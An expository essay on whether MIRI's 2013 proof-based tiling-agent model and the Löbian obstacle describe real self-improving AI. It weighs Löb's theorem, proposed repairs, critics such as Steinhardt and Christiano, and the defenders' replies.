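# Whether Proof-Based Models of Self-Modifying Agents Misdescribe Real Self-Improving AI

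## The proof-based model and where Löb's theorem stops it

A self-improving AI rewrites its own program or builds another system to carry on its work. The resulting agent is its successor. With ordinary software, a programmer decides whether a new version is better, but a self-improving system has to make all or part of that decision itself. Some researchers treat the decision as a problem in mathematical logic. They study the conditions under which an agent could prove, before it switches a successor on, that the successor will serve the same goal.

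Most of the later discussion builds on a model from June 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The abstract in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) describes a "tiling" agent as one that approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve further agents like themselves, in a repeating pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that such an agent, when specified in the most direct way, cannot approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. They named this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

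Both sides accept Löb's theorem but disagree about what it has to do with real machines. Critics point out that today's AI systems learn from data, have no axioms and prove nothing before they act, and that engineers accept a new version because it does well in tests. Defenders answer that the difficulty returns in other forms when the proofs are removed, or that a model simple enough to fail in a precise way exposes something nobody yet understands about this kind of reasoning. Judging between them requires knowing what the model assumes and which steps of the argument depend on each assumption.

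### The parts of the model

The agent reasons in a formal theory, T, which consists of a fixed list of starting statements, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a simple program can check it. T proves a statement if some proof ends with it. Two standard choices for T are Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. T is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. Consistency is the weaker property, since a consistent theory can still prove something false.

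Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every list of formulas a number, much as a computer stores text as numbers, so "this list is a proof of that formula" becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers. "T proves φ", where φ (phi) stands for any statement, is therefore a statement in T's own language, and logicians write it □φ. Even if φ is a claim about a reservoir, □φ is the claim that a certain list of symbols exists. The whole difficulty comes from the difference between these two claims, which are easy to confuse.

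The agent's goal is a single sentence, G, which is either true or false of the world. For a reservoir controller, G might be "the reservoir never overflows". The controller may take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". (*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* gives the full 2013 condition, which is slightly looser. The proof must show that the action leads either to the goal or to no important change, so an agent that finds no proof can stay inactive.) Such proofs require axioms about pumps and rainfall, which T is assumed to contain. Switching on a new control program is an action like opening a valve, so T must prove "if I switch on this program, then G".

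Jürgen Schmidhuber had a similar idea before MIRI. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked with a very similar design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and showed that Schmidhuber's machine faces the same obstacle.

### Approving what one cannot predict

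The controller might be able to check a new program no smarter than itself by predicting everything the program will ever do and comparing each action with G. It cannot check a smarter program this way, because an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the "Vingean principle", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable agent whose particular actions one cannot predict.

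People often conclude that a system will act competently without being able to predict its actions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from that they reasonably concluded that it would try to win and would play competently.

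In the model, the principle restricts what the parent, the agent that builds the successor, may use in its proof. The parent can prove statements that begin "for every action b that the successor takes", and it can read the successor's code to verify that the valve motors run only after a valid proof has arrived. It cannot simulate the successor to find out what it will do on a particular day. The successor will also act on sensor readings that the parent has never had. To cover these case by case, the parent would have to check over a million combinations for only twenty on-off sensors, and each added sensor would double that number.

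This is also why MIRI chose proofs. In MIRI's view, the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not capture abstract reasoning about a smarter agent. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking any of them individually. MIRI considered formal proof the best model of such reasoning then available, though it thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proof alone.

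### The step that fails

Suppose the controller has designed a successor with the same theory T, the same goal G and a much better method of searching for proofs. The natural argument for switching it on has four lines.

1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action serves the goal. (The parent establishes this by reading the code.)
2. So, for any action b that the successor takes, T proves "if b, then G".
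3. So, for any action b that the successor takes, if b, then G.
4. The successor takes b, and therefore G.

The difficult step is from line 2 to line 3, from □φ to φ, where φ is "if b, then G". A human engineer takes this step without noticing, because she believes that T is sound. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the first agent's builders relied on this belief to justify its design, and that we would like the agent to justify its successor by the same argument. But the agent can reason only in T, so it can reach line 3 only if T itself proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ of the relevant form.

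Löb's theorem severely limits when that can happen. If T is at least as strong as PA and proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. So if T does not prove a statement, it also does not prove that a proof of that statement in T would guarantee its truth.

The discussion under *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an example. The sentence "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" is true, because PA does not prove that 3 × 5 = 35, and a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true. But PA cannot prove this sentence, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 3 × 5 = 35.

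The proof of the theorem is short. It uses a sentence L that Gödel's numbering allows one to construct, and that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves "if □φ, then φ". Then:

1. Imagine that T proves L. T then proves "if □L, then φ", since that is what L amounts to. T also proves □L, since T can verify any proof it has. Putting the two together, T proves φ. T is strong enough to carry out this piece of reasoning itself, so T proves "if □L, then □φ".
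2. By supposition T proves "if □φ, then φ". Chaining the two conditionals, T proves "if □L, then φ".
3. But "if □L, then φ" is just L. So T has now proved L.
4. Having proved L, T can verify the proof, so T proves □L.
5. From "if □L, then φ" and □L, T proves φ.

These steps work for any φ, whether or not it is true. If T proved the step from line 2 to line 3 for every action, then T would prove "if b, then G" for every action open to the successor, including opening the inlet in a flood with the reservoir full. The rule that the agent acts only on proofs would then no longer rule anything out. The case where φ is "0 = 1" is even worse. The sentence "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. A theory that proved the step for all statements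 would therefore be inconsistent and would prove everything.

Exchanging T for something more powerful does not help, since Löb's theorem applies to the more powerful theory as well.

For any particular number m and any φ, PA proves "if m is a proof of φ, then φ". *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls this explicit reflection. If m encodes a proof of φ, PA proves φ by that same proof, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA proves that it does not, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. A parent could therefore approve a successor's actions one at a time if the successor sent back each of its proofs, but the parent would have to remain as a permanent checker and the successor could never take over from it. To hand over its work, an agent needs to approve in advance, on general grounds, proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem rules out that kind of approval.

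### Why the missing step cannot simply be added

One could give the agent an extra axiom, the principle that whatever a successor with the same theory proves is true, but Löb's theorem shows that this would make the agent inconsistent. Two stories illustrate the problem in ordinary terms.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a mathematician who believes a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor vouched for it. She has carefully checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and never states a theorem without proof. The advisor accepted the theorem from her own advisor for the same reasons, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has a reason to believe the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it. In a sound system, each advisor has to reason in a weaker theory than the student who relies on her, so the chain must end at someone who proved the theorem.

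Fallenstein and Soares consider a chain that runs forward in time. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and find itself in the same position a moment later with its code unchanged. It reasons that next time it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it need not press it now. It can reason the same way at every later moment, so the button never gets pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, because it cannot pass from "I will have a proof" to "it will happen", so it presses the button. On this reading, the Löbian obstacle comes with a protection that the agent needs, and a repair that removes the obstacle must keep that protection.

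The button story involves no axioms or rules of inference, only an agent relying on its later self, and Fallenstein and Soares take that as a sign that the problem is wider than their formalism. But the story requires an endless future, because an agent with a deadline eventually reaches a last moment, when it has no later self to leave the job to. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* anticipates this objection and replies that standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so a theory that went wrong in them would be inconsistent even if the actual world were finite. This reply is a good defense of the logic, but it has less force for an agent whose goals all have deadlines.

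### Weaker successors and other repairs

Since T cannot prove its own soundness, the most obvious repair is to have each agent approve only successors that reason in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a base theory such as ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms needed to get from line 2 to line 3. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅, and the sequence ends at T₀ after seven rewrites.

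Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite stages to a theory T_ω, in which an agent can justify trusting any of them. But an agent using T_ω must still give its successor a theory with a specific finite number, and each later successor must get a lower-numbered one until none remain. The same happens from any infinite starting point, because a descending sequence of such stages always ends after finitely many steps.

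Successors also lose real ability as their theories get weaker. The *Walkthrough* illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever order she cuts in. PA can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. PA together with the axioms "if PA proves φ, then φ" can prove it for all heights. So a parent with the stronger theory can settle questions that a successor using only PA cannot, which is strange if the successor is supposed to be an improvement.

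A parent agent cannot prove the consistency of a successor whose theory includes the parent's. Arbital's *Löbstacle* derives this in a few lines: if the successor's theory contains all the parent's axioms and some more, a proof that the successor is consistent would give the parent a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Its further conclusion, that an agent can build only strictly weaker successors, is slightly too strong, because two theories can be incomparable, each proving things the other does not. A reader of the draft made this point in the thread *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI 2)*, noting that Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA.

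Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives two repairs that stop the countdown. In the first, each theory in an endless chain implies that the next one's proofs can be trusted, but only under a condition that it can prove for each link individually and not for all links at once. No agent in the chain falls below a fixed minimum strength. However, in the version that the *Walkthrough* describes, the agent has a false belief, because its theory proves that ZF, a standard set theory, is inconsistent. The second repair, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown number k to the language. While k is above zero, the agent may treat its successor's proofs as true, and each handover lowers k by one. The resulting theory is consistent however large k is, but the agent can never prove that k is above zero, and nobody has explained what k would stand for among an agent's beliefs.

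Benja Fallenstein found a better repair later in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of theories, all of them sound, in which each proves that the next is right about claims of one particular form: "at every time t, such and such holds", where a computer can check the condition for any given t. In a world that a computer could simulate, "the reservoir never overflows" has this form. The controller could therefore approve an unlimited line of successors on general grounds, with no false beliefs and no countdown. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the repair leaves the procrastination paradox shut out. This seems to me — or rather, to anyone who puts the two examples side by side — 

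a real narrowing of the obstacle, which weighs most on goals of bringing something about and much less on goals of preventing something. Fallenstein and Soares still counted a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later built a related repair, model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL4, at the cost of assuming an axiom about very large infinite sets.

### Three idealizations and a test for them

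An idealization is an assumption, known to be false of real systems, that a modeller makes to state a problem exactly. Critics dispute three idealizations in the 2013 model.

The agent acts only on proofs, whether it is opening a valve or building a successor, and ignores any evidence that falls short of proof, however strong. Its axioms are also fixed, so a long record of T's theorems turning out true doesn't allow it to rely on T any further. (The 2013 paper lets sensor readings enter as new axioms, but only if the parent can show beforehand that true readings will do no harm.) The agent's goal is a sentence, G, which every possible future either satisfies or fails to satisfy.

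A false assumption is not much of an objection to a model, since nearly every useful model contains some. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguishes falsehoods that scientists introduce to make a problem tractable, and expect to remove as methods improve, from falsehoods that reduce a model to the factors that produce the effect. Defenders of the proof-based model have used both ideas. The first kind of justification is that proofs were the tool logicians had available. The second is that the button story still holds without any logic. This is a much bolder claim, because it implies that self-trust produces the difficulty and that the proofs are incidental.

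Both claims can be tested by relaxing the idealization and checking whether a given result survives. If it does, the idealization is harmless for that result; otherwise it is misleading. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Accounting for their size and attraction barely changes the predicted pressure of thin air, so the idealization is harmless there. But an ideal gas also never turns to liquid, however cold it gets, and that result no longer holds once the model includes attraction.

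The test also depends on how one words the result. A useful wording is that an agent has no general ground for approving a successor that reasons at least as strongly as it does. Narrower or vaguer wordings would settle the dispute without an argument. If the result is that T does not prove "if T proves φ, then φ", it disappears by definition when proofs are removed from the model, and the critics are right. If the result is only that trusting oneself is difficult, it survives almost any change to the model, and the defenders are right.

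Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, replaced the goal sentence with a comparison of expected utilities. His agent takes an action only after proving that the action does at least as well, on average, as a default policy. He also allowed for failed attempts to build a successor, cosmic rays and hardware failures. In both versions the parent must still prove that whatever the successor's theory proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out when the two theories are the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing goal, at least for an agent with a definite utility function to put in its place. The rule of acting only on proofs does matter, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which credits Stuart Armstrong with observing, in the same year as the original draft, that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

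## The case that real AI shares none of the model's assumptions

Armstrong's point about probabilities fits a broader complaint from people who build learned systems, meaning AI whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. They doubted that such a system would ever be in the 2013 agent's position.

### Human self-trust and the missing example

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI and program verification, argued this at length in 2013, in the discussion under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a LessWrong post that presented MIRI's research as rich in overlooked discoveries. He first pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour well enough for everyday life, and that Löb's theorem doesn't stop them. He asked why an AI should be any worse off. For example, a hydrologist who leaves to study for two years trusts that she will run the reservoir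 better afterwards than she can now. She can't say what her better-informed self will decide, and she has proved nothing about that self, but she has still approved a more capable successor on general grounds.

Other commenters noticed that the example has limits. People do not rewrite their brains, and when someone misjudges what she will do on Tuesday, the mistake usually affects only that day. An agent that misjudges a change to its own decision procedure carries the mistake into everything it does afterwards. So the human case shows that a reasoner can rely on its later self without meeting the obstacle, but it is little evidence of how safe that reliance is when the reasoner is changing how it reasons. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt whether they differed because he thought some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, would escape Löb's theorem and still be safe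 enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said that this was essentially right, though neither of them could yet describe such a form of reasoning.

Steinhardt objected mainly to MIRI's method. He thought that anyone who suspects an abstract theorem will cause trouble should produce a concrete system in which it does, and he had not seen MIRI do so. The cases he knew from his own work, including programs that routinely prove facts about other programs, suggested that the theorem would not cause trouble. Fallenstein replied that toy agents that run into the obstacle are easy to specify exactly, but that nobody in 2013 could specify a real self-rewriting AI of any kind, let alone one that runs into the obstacle. That was a fair answer at the time, when the lack of a real example was weak evidence for either side. It gets weaker as self-improving systems appear, since anyone can then check whether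 they run into the obstacle.

In another LessWrong discussion, Steinhardt objected that MIRI's model separates self-modification too sharply from everything else, because almost any form of learning changes the learner. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its numerical weights, and each adjustment produces a slightly different system. If the reservoir controller revises its rainfall forecasts every night, the controller that opens the valves each morning is slightly different from the previous day's. Self-modification in this sense is routine in machine learning, and Löb's theorem has never prevented it.

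All of this is true, but the controller in the example never decides anything about its own revision. Its engineers chose the learning rule that updates it. The question of approval comes up only when the system helps decide how it will be changed, for instance by proposing a new learning rule or picking the data used to train its replacement. Steinhardt's observation shows that a great deal of self-improvement can happen without approval, but not that approval is easy when a system has to give it. Defenders can also reply that if learning and self-modification are the same thing, then questions about self-trust apply to ordinary learning as well.

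### From logic to statistics

Bill Hibbard based the objection on the history of AI in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first released in 2014). He himself listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations. He noted that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and cited work by Sunehag and Hutter on how much less efficient logical reasoning is for a system that has to deal with the real world. In his view, logical certainty brings an inefficiency that rules out intelligent behaviour. The large language models that have since come to dominate the field are also learned systems, which supports his account.

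Hibbard's other argument is more interesting, because it would apply even if logic were cheap. He calls logical certainty an illusion. When the reservoir controller proves "if I open this valve, the reservoir never overflows", it starts from axioms about rainfall and pumps. To arrive at such axioms from observations, someone must assume how probable different worlds were before any observations came in, and must also assume that the controller's memory has not corrupted its records. Hibbard considers these assumptions arbitrary, so a proof about the reservoir is no more reliable than a statistical estimate about the reservoir. (He exempts pure mathematics, where nothing depends on observation, and he argues separately that an agent in a finite universe can do without theories to which Löb's theorem applies.)

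This undermines the reasons for choosing proofs more than it undermines the theorem. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "T proves φ" to φ wherever T's axioms came from and however doubtful they are. But the controller was trying to establish that everything T proves is true, and a theory that contains detailed claims about rainfall and pumps is almost certainly wrong somewhere. A sensible agent wouldn't believe everything T proves, even if it could. It would believe that T's conclusions are usually right, and more often right about pumps than about rainfall. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out that belief, at least in the form the 2013 paper uses.

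### Trying the successor out

One commenter in the 2013 discussion thought that an agent should learn whether a successor is usually right by running it. The commenter described a design called GOLUM, which builds new agents and tests them in simulation. It can sample many simulated environments and look especially for those in which the old and new programs behave differently. Another commenter thought that any general AI could extrapolate roughly from experience, which is how people predict their own behavior.

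The Vingean principle is compatible with testing a successor by simulation. Deep Blue's programmers could not work out its moves in advance, but they could let it play and count the wins. A parent with enough computing power can likewise watch a smarter successor do work that the parent could not do itself. However, simulations cover only the situations that somebody simulated, plus whatever one may infer about similar ones, so they cover less than a proof about "every action b that the successor takes", which also applies to situations nobody has thought of.

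A third commenter offered a thought experiment that separates easy changes from hard ones. An AI bakes cakes with a robot arm in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, so the designers add a safety module that vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. They then let the AI edit its own code, subject to the same veto, and the AI proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The commenter asked whether the module would veto this change.

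Suppose an AI proposes replacing a sorting routine with another that returns the same sorted list. Its safety module can approve the change without relying on anybody's future reasoning. Many software improvements are like this and don't raise the Löbian obstacle. But suppose the designers have also allowed the AI to edit the safety module. If the AI proposes a better one, the old module must estimate how well the new one will judge plans that neither has seen. The critics' case depends on whether evidence, without proof, is good enough to approve that kind of change.

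Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on probabilistic approaches to the obstacle, gave the fullest argument for this view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose that an agent A estimates things as well as people do and wants what we want, which Christiano writes as a utility function U. A is considering whether to build another agent, B. A can estimate the expected value of U given that B exists, just as it estimates any other quantity. Since A estimates as well as people do, it won't predictably overestimate or underestimate this value, so it will give B's existence about the right weight. A needs no special principle of trust to do this. If B is also trying to maximize U, A will see that B tends to be good to have around, in the same way that it sees anything else.

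Christiano compares trusting oneself to trusting a wise colleague. The colleague's opinion can be strong evidence, but a new consideration can overturn it. He says people have no axiom of self-trust and trust themselves to the extent that they have observed themselves to be trustworthy. The 2013 agent needs the unconditional statement "if T proves φ, then φ" for a whole class of statements at once, but an agent of Christiano's kind does not.

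Christiano also considers the worry that if designers leave a valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI, it may regard the pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too, making the omission permanent. He doubts this, because a system that aims to predict accurately will come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce accurate predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. The worry is much more serious for an agent with fixed axioms than for one that learns.

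Christiano's argument is weakest in its starting assumption that the agent already estimates as well as people do and already shares our values. He then shows that nothing further is needed. But people have had little practice at estimating the effects of agents much smarter than themselves, so "as good as people" may not be very good here. Christiano replies in part that talk of billions of self-modifications is misleading and that "tens" would be more accurate. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency nearly fourteenfold, and by then the improved system has made most of the earlier design work obsolete. Old versions can also watch new ones operate. He concedes that nobody yet understands how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or exactly what it then knows. But he thinks these questions call for different techniques from MIRI's, and that developers will have to answer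 them anyway to reach human-level AI.

### The argument in premises

These objections come from several people who did not coordinate, but they fit together into one argument with four premises.

1. Real self-improving AI will consist of learned systems, which act on estimates, revise what they rely on as evidence comes in, and have no goal sentence. (Opponents can reply that working systems do use proofs and fixed axioms in places. People also disagree about whether a learned system has any definite goal that it could pass on.)
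2. An agent that acts on estimates can rely on a successor as far as the evidence warrants, without ever needing the general statement that the successor's conclusions are true. (The dispute here is mathematical. Some relative of Löb's theorem might also limit agents that assign probabilities and have limited time to compute.)
3. Such evidence is strong enough for the changes that a self-improving system will actually make, including long series of them. (This depends on how errors add up over many changes, and on how existing systems decide which changes to keep.)
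4. Developers will learn whatever else they need to know about self-trust in the normal course of building capable AI, or can leave it to the AI. (Defenders deny this. They think that the model exposes a gap that ordinary progress will not close, or that the question is worth keeping even without the logic.)

Premise 1 is enough to establish the weak form of the objection, that the model is unrealistic. The strong form, that the model's central difficulty will not arise for real systems, also requires premises 2 and 3. People who hold the weak claim often write as if the strong one followed, but a false assumption may be harmless. If premise 2 fails, learned systems will face the obstacle in another form. If premise 3 fails, they will avoid the problem Löb's theorem creates but still lack adequate grounds for approving a successor. Premise 4 makes a further claim about what researchers should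 spend their time on.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026), which is unrelated to the 2013 model, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to regard more capable systems as a danger, even when they result from its own self-improvement. Peter Salib takes most of his arguments from the literature on the risks AI poses to humans and applies them to an AI considering a successor. His argument requires no axioms or proofs. He allows that some systems might lack the abilities needed to recognize the risk, and that others might solve the problem of giving a successor the right goals. If he is right, an agent that uses no formal logic could still be unable to find good grounds for trusting a smarter successor. It would hesitate because the successor might really be dangerous, whereas Löb's theorem blocks the 2013 agent even when its successor is trustworthy.

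### What outside reviewers concluded

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, collected opinions on MIRI's recent work from four technical advisers and eight academics while deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI (2016) itself called the academics' reviews "generally negative". The reviews are weaker evidence about the proof-based model than they seem, because only one of the five results under review, Fallenstein and Kumar's work in the theorem prover HOL4, dealt with agents that reason about similar agents. The other four concerned probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

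In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside expert called that paper's results an important milestone and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the expert also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any actual self-updating program. The concrete example Steinhardt had asked for three years earlier was still missing.

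Both internal reviewers accepted the weak claim and leaned towards the strong one. One expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but don't depend on theorems, and concluded that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue". The other thought the obstacle probably disappears for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. He or she expected developers to train systems to reason well and then observe how reliable they are, but warned that anyone who thinks the question is clearly settled has probably not engaged seriously with the argument for MIRI's side.

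Steinhardt and Christiano were two of the four advisers, and one internal review explicitly endorses Christiano's essay. The reviews reconsider the earlier objections carefully, but this overlap makes them only partly independent support for those objections.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the research's potential "particularly tentative", and reported that Christiano, despite his doubts about this problem, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review, estimated in 2017 that research of this general type, even if it reached maturity, had about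 a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI. This was partly because he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. His figure covers MIRI's work on decision theory and uncertainty as well as on successors, so it is not an estimate for the 2013 model alone. That same year Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) still ranked the wider programme among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

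Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He granted the weak claim, that practical advanced AI will "almost certainly not be logic-based". He also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into analogous problems, and said that MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into mathematics. But he disagreed that using heuristics avoids the problem. A heuristic approximates some ideal way of reasoning, and if that ideal fails when applied to itself, the approximation probably won't do well either. Diagonalization, the technique that produces self-referring sentences like L in the proof of Löb's theorem, is not specific to logic.

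Soares guessed that the remaining disagreement mostly had two other sources. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was harder to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

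## The case that the simplified model exposes a real gap

Soares could agree with so much of the reviewers' criticism because MIRI's researchers had never offered the model as a description of a real machine. When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI 2)*, he called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He and Herreshoff had chosen first-order logic, the standard formal language for axioms and proofs, because logicians already had tools for making a formal system reason about itself. Yudkowsky thought it was a poor way to represent most environments outside a computer chip. Two months later, in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model" and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities.

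The defenders claim that anyone who can't solve even the simplified problem has missed something about the real one. Pointing out that real systems don't prove theorems doesn't answer that claim. The defenders gave several reasons for it, some much better than others.

### Perfect chess on an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky justified studying the simplified model by comparing it to chess. He argued that describing a perfect chess program for an infinitely fast computer is still a long way from building Deep Blue, but that someone who can't describe even that program is confused about what playing chess involves and has no hope of writing a chess program for a real computer. He admitted he couldn't be certain the same was true of self-modifying AI, and said research has to start somewhere.

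*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the history behind the comparison. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas in chess no particular move follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a machine that would play perfectly by examining every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, so he then described a shorter one that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later, with the help of several further ideas.

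The unlimited solution helped enormously in chess, because the practical programs were cut-down versions of it. It helped less in Go. The same exhaustive search solves Go in principle, but counting stones halfway through a game is a poor guide to who is winning, and Go programs stayed well below the best professionals for decades. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by combining search, as Shannon had proposed for chess, with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. The unlimited solution played no part in recognizing photographs. Engineers trained networks to recognize cats from labelled pictures without first working out what perfect cat recognition would be.

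*Unbounded analysis* states a strong form of the principle, that if you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you can't solve it with less. This is true almost by definition, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one. But it doesn't follow that people must first find or understand a solution that uses infinite computing power. The cat-recognizing network would run on an infinite computer, yet its builders still couldn't have written down how to recognize a cat. The chess comparison is a good argument for anyone who wants to understand a self-improving system before building it, but it is much weaker against someone who is content to train one and test it.

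Unlimited computing makes chess easier without changing the rules. The 2013 model also makes the successor problem easier, by giving the agent unlimited time to look for proofs, but it makes the problem harder by requiring a proof where a real agent could settle for good evidence. Failure at a problem that is easier in every respect suggests that the original would defeat us too, but failure in the 2013 model may come from the proof requirement.

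The article advises checking what a simplification has removed. Letting the parent simulate its successor exactly, for example, would remove the difficulty only by ruling out the smarter successors that people wanted to understand. The article considers the logical model a better simplification, because nobody knew how to build a satisfactory tiling agent even there. It concedes that the obstacle is quite possibly an artifact of the logical setup, with no counterpart for agents that use probabilities, but it challenges readers who think so to show how probabilistic reasoning resolves the problem. That is a fair request, and Christiano tries to meet it by arguing that an agent can simply estimate a successor's value, though he has not yet stated the argument mathematically.

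### The millionth successor

Fallenstein had a better argument, which came out of her 2013 exchange with Steinhardt. He had sketched a way for an AI to check its own rewrites. Suppose the AI is going to replace the function that chooses its actions, and must show that after some point the new function will always score higher than the old one would have. This may be hopeless for an arbitrary replacement, but the AI can choose one that is easy to analyse. It divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, lists every transition between groups (including any it can't rule out), and checks the resulting diagram mechanically. For example, a reservoir controller might divide the water level into twenty bands and confirm that no path leads to the top one.

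Fallenstein replied that methods like this depend on knowing in detail what the new program does. She was worried about a program that writes a program that writes a program, where the last one learns things the original builders never knew. If the first system is AI 1, its builders can't work out how AI 1,000,000 will operate, because AI 999,999 will design it on principles they don't understand. They need a general argument that AI 1,000,000 is safe because AI 999,999 builds only safe AIs, which it does because AI 999,998 builds only safe AIs, and so on back to AI 1. AI 1 is not much smarter than its builders, so it can't foresee how AI 1,000,000 will operate either, and it needs the same argument. If it acts only on proofs, Löb's theorem prevents it from using that argument.

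Steinhardt had also suggested requiring every rewrite to come with a proof that it is safe. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI started with this scheme, which runs into Löb's theorem.

She also didn't think that simulation could solve the problem. An early rewrite must still lead to the intended results once the AI has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having a solar system's worth of computers. In a conversation about strategy that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky made the related point that ten thousand successful trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not 10,001 draws from the same barrel, because the circumstances have changed. Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them for exactly what they covered but doubted that they would apply beyond that.

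Fallenstein's argument contains two claims, and the first is very hard to deny. If a chain of successors is long, and each is smarter than the last, then trust in the distant ones has to rest on some general reason that passes down the chain. Inspection can't do it. Her second claim is that formal proof is the only known way to reach enough confidence in such reasoning, which is how Löb's theorem comes in. (How much confidence is enough depends on how many changes there will be.)

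The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose every AI in the chain contains the same checking program, which approves a successor only if the successor also contains that program, connected in the same way. Each AI can confirm this by comparing code. It doesn't need to believe that whatever its theory proves is true, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, and the checker reaches AI 1,000,000 unchanged. But no AI in the chain has concluded that the checker is any good; only the builders did, once, at the beginning. If they made a mistake, every descendant inherits it and none is allowed to correct it.

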